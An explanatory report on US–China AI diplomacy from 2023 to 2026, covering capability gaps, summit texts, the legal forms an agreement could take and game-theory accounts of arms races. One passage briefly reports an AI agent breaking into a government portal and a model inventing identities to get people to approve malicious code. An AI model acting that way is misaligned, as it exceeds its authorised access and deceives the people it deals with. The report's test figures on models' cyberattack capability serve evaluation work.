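# Prospects for a US–China agreement on AI amid rivalry over military applications, chips and electric vehicles

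## The two powers, the technology and what an agreement could be

The United States and China make most of the world's strongest AI systems, and each regards the other as its chief AI rival. They compete over the military use of AI, the chips that AI runs on, and electric cars, which increasingly depend on both AI and chips. In 2026 they also began to negotiate. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times, and in September their governments set up official talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue.

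### Frontier models, compute and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write, program, read images and work through long tasks, whereas older AI systems each did one job. To train it, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips adjust the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until its answers improve. MiniMax M4, a Chinese model released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights, according to *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The leading US companies keep their weights secret and sell access. Many Chinese developers have published theirs, and no government can recall these "open-weight" models.

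Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, about a sixth as many. The United States has far more compute than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's total and China about 10%.

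Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. US controls cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. China has its own controls, most notably on rare earths, metals used in strong magnets.

### Why the three contests belong together

Weapons, data centres and cars use many of the same parts. A data centre holds tens of thousands of chips built for the repetitive arithmetic of AI. A car with automated driving carries a smaller chip for the same arithmetic, along with cameras, radar, often a laser range-finder, and software that turns their signals into a picture of the road. A drone that must find its target without a radio link needs much the same equipment.

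Some companies also work in both AI and cars. Nvidia sells chips to data centres and to carmakers. Huawei supplies driving systems to Chinese car brands and designs the Ascend chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that Ascend is one of several Chinese chip families that can run the DeepSeek V4 model. A rule that Washington writes with missiles in mind can therefore affect a car company, and Beijing can respond to a chip restriction by withholding magnets that both carmakers and arms manufacturers need.

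The same officials also handle several of these issues. One bureau of the US Commerce Department administers both the chip controls and the restrictions on Chinese technology in connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks. The AI dialogue came out of the trade negotiations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides. A dispute over tariffs or chips therefore quickly reaches the people who would have to negotiate about AI.

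### How far apart the best models are

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models scored 18 points below the best American one on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The Chinese model MiniMax-M4 scored 47, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*. MiniMax-M4 cost $1.74 per test task, against $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. IT之家 reported that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, would not promise that the company's next model will beat Claude Opus 5.5, the American model that led the index in October.

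The size of the gap depends a lot on how it is measured. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its old index in late October, the distance between the leader and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12, though the models had not changed. (Moonshot had announced Kimi's weights but not yet released them.) The new index draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on. It also drops some easier material on which many models scored near the top. Both changes widen the differences between scores, and the published figures do not separate their effects. The gap also varied by task. Kimi beat every other model on a test of work at a computer's command line, but scored 34% on scientific research tasks, where the top score was 63%.

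US government testers found a similar pattern in the spring. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose had shown it level with US models only two months old, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and fits both sets of numbers to the results. On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the American model had roughly twelve times the odds of solving any given task. These results call for some caution because CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's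 published scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

Epoch AI, which has no such stake, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, a category that Chinese developers lead, were four months behind closed ones on average.

Other measures show almost no gap. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% American lead in March. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Using a different ranking, Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China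 narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

These numbers can all be right because they measure different things. Voters on Arena mostly judge ordinary conversation, where a model months behind the frontier can be just as pleasant to use, and a percentage difference in scores can't be converted into months. Estimating the lag in months is also difficult, because companies release models in jumps and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst must compare the Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it, or fit smooth lines through both countries' records. The first two methods misstate the lag in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the third, which CAISI also used for its trend. The best-supported estimate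 for 2026, based on the difficult and private tests, is a lag of four to eight months. The December scores show no sign that it is shrinking.

Hacking skill matters more than conversational skill for the security questions the two governments might discuss, and Chinese models are far behind American ones in hacking. In July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A model that is behind can still do harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart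 and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

A country's standing in AI depends on more than its models. In the Stanford figures, American private investment reached $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion, while China led in patents, publications, energy infrastructure and the installation of industrial robots (The Next Web, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's openness with its models strengthens its industry. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. That difference would matter for any agreement on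 how companies build or release models, since Beijing would have many more developers to supervise.

Perceptions of the size of the US lead also affect the diplomacy, because an American negotiator who believes the lead is comfortable and a Chinese one who sees near-parity will value the same limit very differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and called the Chinese "substantially behind us". Fudan University, which recounts his remarks, doubts that the lead is as large as he implied and argues that Washington worries more that China will be first to use good, cheap models across its economy.

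### The offices that would carry it out

- The US Treasury, under Bessent, leads the trade negotiations with China and has a large part in managing the AI talks.
- The US Commerce Department licenses chip exports and, through CAISI, tests frontier models.
- The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fields military AI and houses the National Security Agency.
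- China's Ministry of Commerce takes part in the trade talks and administers China's export controls.
- China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts the diplomacy and led the Chinese delegation at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024.
- The People's Liberation Army, China's military, answers to a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs.

None of these can deliver an AI agreement alone. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which power rests mostly with people who do not know how to test a frontier model. CAISI has the most testing experience among the American agencies, but it works through voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot stop a release. A June 2026 executive order invites developers to submit their strongest models for classified review up to 30 days before release, but does not require it. China has even less to build on, because no office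 is clearly in charge of judging frontier risks.

### From parallel statements to a treaty

Governments can write down an understanding in several ways, and the choice settles what each side owes and who has to approve it.

| Form | What it binds a government to | How a successor can drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | Nothing jointly; each side publishes its own wording | Stop repeating it |
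| Political commitment | A public promise with no force in law | Announce a change of policy, or just act differently |
| Memorandum of understanding | Written procedures between named offices, usually without legal force | Give notice, or let the meetings lapse |
| Executive agreement | Obligations under international law, which the president accepts without a two-thirds Senate vote | Give notice under the agreement's terms |
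| Treaty | Obligations under international law, after two thirds of the senators present consent | Give notice, usually with a waiting period |

Parallel statements are quick to issue and let each side use its own wording, but the two texts may differ. Asia Society observed that after the Beijing summit in May 2026, China announced the coming AI talks as a formal result of the meeting, while Washington at first published no matching statement.

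In a political commitment, both governments at least make the same promise. But a later government can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration had treated as a political commitment. A memorandum of understanding is more practical, because it sets out what particular officials are to do. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed two in 2014, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. Whether such a document is binding depends on its wording, not on its title alone.

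Executive agreements create legal obligations, and some last. The United States and China have repeatedly renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement, most recently in December 2024. But if a president accepts an agreement without Congress, a successor can usually withdraw from it the same way. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice.

A treaty is much harder to enter, because it needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present, but it is not much harder to leave. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan as part of recognising Beijing, and Trump took the United States out of a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and no election brings in a successor with different plans. But Beijing does suspend arrangements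 when relations sour, as it did with several military channels in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan.

So making an agreement more formal adds less permanence than one might expect. But it can secure the consent of Congress, which an agreement restricting private companies would probably need. A president can promise on his own authority what the armed forces will or will not do. He has no general power to license AI models, although Asia Society notes that the Commerce Department has used export law to bar foreign nationals from one Anthropic model. Until Congress passed a law, a promise that American companies will stop short of some capability would depend on their goodwill.

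The staffing of talks may matter as much as an agreement's legal form. The 2024 Geneva talks never had a second round, which Asia Society blames mainly on delegations of diplomats and White House staff who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. A simpler explanation also fits the facts, which is that the new US administration did not want to continue its predecessor's project. Fudan University dates the standstill to Trump's return to office in early 2025.

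Asia Society expects the present talks to lead to a process of at least one to two years rather than a single treaty. This process would produce contacts between testing bodies, political supervision of those contacts, and confidence-building measures. These measures, such as a hotline or advance notice, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. The process would start with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both governments already acknowledge as dangers.

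## What the two governments have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese presidents have met six times since November 2023, and their officials have held two known rounds of talks on AI, but the two governments have signed no bilateral document on the subject. After each meeting, each government published its own account, so the safest way to check a supposed agreement is to compare the two. Matching wording means both sides have publicly made the same promise, while a point that appears in only one account is one side's report of a conversation.

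### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Biden mainly wanted to reopen the military channels that Beijing had suspended the year before, and Xi wanted relief from US technology controls, which Washington had tightened a month earlier. AI was a smaller item. The White House reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and the Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. Neither account gave a date or an agenda for the talks.

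A few days before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, such as drones, and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government's account of the meeting included such a pledge. If the report was right, the two sides dropped the only item that would have restricted a weapon but kept the promise to hold talks.

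The two governments took six months to arrange talks on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold them that spring. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May and issued no joint statement. They discussed the risks of AI, global governance and other matters of concern to either side, according to Sun (2026) in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. The American delegates complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegates complained about US restrictions on China's AI industry.

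The two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after the Geneva talks, although Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the talks made AI a standing item in official dialogue. Sun's Tsinghua colleague Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds such a long gap between the two leading AI powers remarkable. Like Asia Society, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, link the stall to who was in the delegations. They want senior officials and real technical experts to attend together.

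In 2024 the two governments co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations General Assembly. China supported an American resolution in March on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States supported a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. The resolutions were not binding, which made this cooperation easy.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was the two countries' first common position on AI and nuclear weapons.

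Neither government has released its drafts, but the public record shows where the idea came from. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. The Geneva talks two weeks later produced no such statement. In July Beijing suspended its arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan, leaving the AI discussions and direct contacts between the two leaders' offices as the remaining channels. Sullivan discussed AI safety with Wang in Beijing in August, and the sentence on human control appeared in November, when Biden had two months left in office.

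The promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control required little of either side. The United States had already made it with its allies, and China had no known plan to let a machine decide on a launch. It still had some value, because rival governments rarely put even obvious points about nuclear weapons in writing together, and Chinese officials had left the American invitation unanswered for six months.

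The Lima statement is a political commitment that is not legally binding, and the presidents signed nothing. It is also weakly worded, since a government can "affirm the need" for something without saying it will do it.

The statement also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that inform that decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a leader with a few minutes to respond ordered a launch, both governments could still say they had complied, because a human made the decision. The statement does not define "control", set a minimum time for deliberation or specify how many people must agree. It contains no rule for conventional weapons and no way for either government to check the other's compliance.

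*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter issue from aisafetychina, summarises Sun's proposals for filling some of these gaps. He would extend the understanding to the other nuclear powers and the United Nations, and have Washington and Beijing work out detailed methods for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic, so the two would have to agree on particular red lines. Britain and France have already made their own pledges, so Russia is the most important of the older nuclear powers that has yet to make one.

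None of this work had begun when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 to halt a trade war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against US chip companies. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI as one of several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting money laundering and infectious disease. No AI talks followed directly, but the truce made it possible for the presidents to visit each other in 2026, and they discussed AI again on the first visit.

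Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington at first published no equivalent statement, but Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina.

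Bessent described the purpose narrowly, as stopping powerful AI models from reaching non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese announcement included no agenda. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which suggests a wider range of subjects.

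Chinese scholars were fairly specific about what Beijing should accept. In the essays that aisafetychina collected, Xiao called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic. She recommended narrow topics where both countries clearly face the same risks, including technical exchanges on safety tests and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted exchanges to be reciprocal, and warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone. She also objected to treating open-source models and cloud services as security threats by default. That objection matters for Bessent's aim because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and non-state actors can already download them.

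The two accounts of the summit also described the overall relationship differently. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the White House wrote that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese officials now put "respect" before those two. Wang Yi says this means respect for each side's territorial integrity, political system and core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing treats the AI dialogue as part of this relationship, so a quarrel over Taiwan could interrupt the AI talks, as one interrupted the arms-control talks in 2024.

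### The September talks and the Washington summit

Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the Beijing summit, but they took about four months to start. By July, officials were planning to hold them shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Each side came to the talks suspicious of the other. According to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were to head the agenda, but Chinese state media and commentators thought that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. Trump called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,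 a "fearmongering" tactic to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both remarks, also describes two incidents that had alarmed the public. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed on 24 September that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency had taken place in the United States during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and science officials had run the 2024 dialogue. Fudan University considered the move to trade negotiators practical because they meet often and already have a working channel, and it expected them to steer the talks towards export controls and the governance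 of models. MacCarthy and Schonander instead wanted to limit the dialogue to an exchange of technical practice, excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. A drawback of the arrangement is that negotiators who handle tariffs, chips and AI together can trade one for another, or hold one back because of another.

Bessent worked on the incident channel, a direct line for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, in the pre-summit meetings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced plans for such a line before the presidents met. Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit late on the final night, and the Chinese government published its text the next day. Each text has three sentences on AI, which parallel those in the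 other.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
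| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Both agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The substantive sentences match almost word for word, so officials must have negotiated them together. The phrase "next exchange" in both texts also shows that the two governments count the September talks as the first.

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his administration to say "super intelligence" instead. The White House plainly means AI in general, but neither text defines its term. Researchers normally use "super intelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, which no one has built. Under that definition, the American text would set up a channel for incidents that can't yet happen. An official who did not want to report an accident with, say, a drone's targeting software could argue that it involved no "super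 intelligence".

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese text doesn't use the term. This difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only American officials describe what Beijing has accepted.

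The timing also differs, since an exchange in October would have satisfied the American "by November" but not the Chinese "in November". More importantly, as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear from either text which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The texts also don't specify which office would run the channel or when it would open.

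The three published sentences mention only an exchange of views, but Chinese leaders described somewhat more. Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and Wang later said the presidents had agreed to prevent misuse jointly. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This may matter for AI because, if an AI system on a ship or aircraft caused a dangerous encounter, officers might well use a military line before one run by trade officials. The Chinese statement gave few details, and Fortune judged that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthrough.

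### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

Guo said on 28 September that China still regarded the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and called the talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 23 October Wang went further and said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

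Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between their systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgment in command of the technology. Neither subject appears in the September texts. Bessent also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

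These were expectations, and only the direct channel rested on an existing agreement. Two days later that channel was still under development, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the APEC summit (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Speaking to the APEC leaders the same day, Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that it has harmful elements that need careful management. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes,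 2026) reports both positions and notes that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. Trump objects to international rules that would restrain American companies, but he has not objected to talks between the two governments, and according to the Chinese account he himself called for cooperation on "super intelligence". If the talks make progress, they will run into trouble, because Wang wants them to lead to global rules. A common testing standard would be a natural first step, and Trump could see it as the beginning of the regulation he says he opposes.

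Xinhua published two English versions of the Chinese account, about 45 minutes apart. In the earlier one, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks of AI's "safety risks". In the later one, *China Focus* (2026), he speaks of its "security risks", and the article adds Trump's remark on super intelligence. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the change in wording is probably just a translator's revision. But American officials use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, so the negotiators will have to know which of the two a sentence covers.

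American accounts of Shenzhen claim more than the Chinese ones. Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Although the headline calls this an agreement, Trump's words describe a shared sentiment.

Bessent made a stronger claim the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he lists as one of the trip's main achievements an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But within one interview, he applied the rule at one point to "any military decisions" that an AI makes and at another only to the launch of a "major military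 operation". Many uses of autonomous weapons, such as a drone that picks its own target in a battle already under way, would break the broader rule but not the narrower one.

Neither Xinhua version mentions a military agreement. The presidents may have discussed the matter and Beijing chose not to publish it, or Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's general remark about human control. Until the Chinese government publishes something similar, the Lima sentence is the only military AI commitment that both sides have put on record.

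On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a separate declaration. They affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies and the reach of international courts. It does not list AI, although a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks would be an obvious place to ask Russia to join the Lima statement.

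### The November round and the Miami meeting

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI round due in November took place or published any result from it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count what the presidents said there as the promised exchange. Officials may instead have held a separate session without announcing it, though neither the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions one.

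Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the final tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will probably be left to that meeting, but doesn't mention any AI business. AI could still come up through the action plan that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Beijing considers the AI dialogue part of that relationship, so the plan would be a natural place to set a new date or list topics for the dialogue.

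### What the agreed texts have in common

The commitments that both governments have published in matching words are short. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons has 17 words in English, and the whole AI passage in the American text of September has 44. Their brevity made them easier to agree on, because defining "control" or "incident" would have forced each side to say which of its own systems it meant.

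The agreements commit the two governments to talk, to set up a line for warnings, and to keep a human involved in a decision that neither had proposed to automate. None of them allows anyone to inspect a laboratory, a data centre or a military system, or limits what either country may build. The agreements fit Xiao's advice to begin where interests overlap, but we cannot tell from them whether the two governments would accept a commitment that required them to give something up.

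It is hard to tell whether the two governments have kept their promises. Outsiders can't observe who controls a nuclear decision, and the September texts set no deadline for the incident channel. The only promise with a date was the exchange due in November.

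## Why rivals find it hard to limit what they compete over

So far neither government has promised to give up any AI capability it wanted to keep. A limit on military AI or frontier models would require each side to give up something it believes protects it, without being sure that the other had done the same. Political scientists worked out why such bargains are rare by studying battleships and nuclear missiles, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

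### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no higher authority can enforce governments' promises, so each has to look after its own safety. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a country takes to become safer make other countries less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. Germans could therefore feel threatened even if British ministers intended no harm.

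The dilemma gets worse when officials fail to recognise it. A government sure of its own peaceful intentions tends to assume that its rival knows them too, so it takes the rival's objections as proof of hostility. It may not even consider restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian–Afghan border, which compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a line but left out the possibility that neither would.

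The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Even a government that is content with what it has will then arm like an aggressor, and in a crisis it will be tempted to strike first. A country can protect itself without alarming anyone when defence is easier and its weapons are recognisably defensive.

AI meets at least one of the two conditions for that bad case, because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and a rival who knows only that the model exists can't tell which use its owner intends. It is less clear whether AI meets the other condition by helping attackers more than defenders.

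### An illustrative example

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image. The numbers are arbitrary and only illustrate the argument.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. By racing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races, so A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

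If racing endangers everyone, perhaps because hurried developers release a system they can't control, both countries suffer an expected loss of x whenever at least one of them races. A country that races alone then gets 4 − x. When x is greater than 1, this is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither country has a reason to break a working agreement.

But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. If B is racing, A suffers the loss whatever it does, but it gets 1 − x by racing and only −x by holding back. The game has become what Jervis, following Rousseau, calls a Stag Hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but each will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to.

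Fear of a shared disaster is therefore not enough, because each side must also expect the other to hold back. If A puts the probability of B's restraint at p, holding back is worth 3p − x(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth p(4 − x) + (1 − p)(1 − x). Holding back is therefore better for A when p is greater than 1/x. If x is 2, A must think B more likely than not to hold back, but if x is 4, a probability just over one in four is enough.

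Two governments that both take the dangers of AI seriously could still race if each doubts that the other does. Washington and Beijing add to that doubt when they dismiss warnings as a ploy to help the other side.

### Relative gains

The example assumes that each country cares only about its own payoff. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) objects to that assumption from the standpoint of realism, which sees fear of other states' power as the main force in world politics. A partner that gains more from a deal may later be a stronger enemy, so a government may turn down a deal that would leave it better off. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state cares about the difference.

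With k at 0.5, racing alone is worth 6 to a country instead of 4, because the country also values being 4 points ahead. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, since the payoffs are equal. The shared loss x must therefore exceed 3, rather than 1, to make racing alone less attractive than mutual restraint. The general threshold is 1 + 4k.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative gains and the pattern of international cooperation*, which appears in Baldwin's *Neoliberalism, neorealism, and world politics*. He granted that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states. But he argued that the obstacle shrinks quickly with more states, because a country that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others that accept such deals. It also shrinks when the underlying problem is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

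Snidal's reply is less reassuring about frontier AI than about trade, because only two countries are near the frontier. There is also no obviously equal limit for them to accept. A freeze at today's level would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, while a ceiling that both could reach would end the American lead. Relative gains should matter much less for keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, since neither government gets ahead of the other if terrorists succeed.

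### Cheating, punishment and commitment

If x is zero again and relative gains don't matter, A may still consider racing in secret after both countries have agreed to hold back. B finds out with probability q and races too, cutting A's payoff to 1. A's expected payoff from cheating is therefore 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. On these numbers, B needs only a slightly better than one-in-three chance of catching A to make that less than the 3 A gets from keeping the agreement. If A also minds relative gains, with k at 0.5, that chance must exceed 60%.

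This calculation assumes that B acts on what it finds. NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If B responds to only half the violations it detects, q must exceed two thirds to deter A, and if it responds to a third or fewer, no amount of inspection will deter A. The record gives the sceptics some support. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2014 but did not leave it until 2019. A five-year delay would be long for an AI agreement, because the technology changes quickly.

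A prompt response may also come too late. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, some settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. They may still be unable to reach one, partly because of the commitment problem, in which at least one side would have a reason to break the settlement later. Powell (2006) traces the different commitment problems Fearon describes to one cause, large and rapid shifts in power. A country that is about to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but its rival has little reason to believe the promise.

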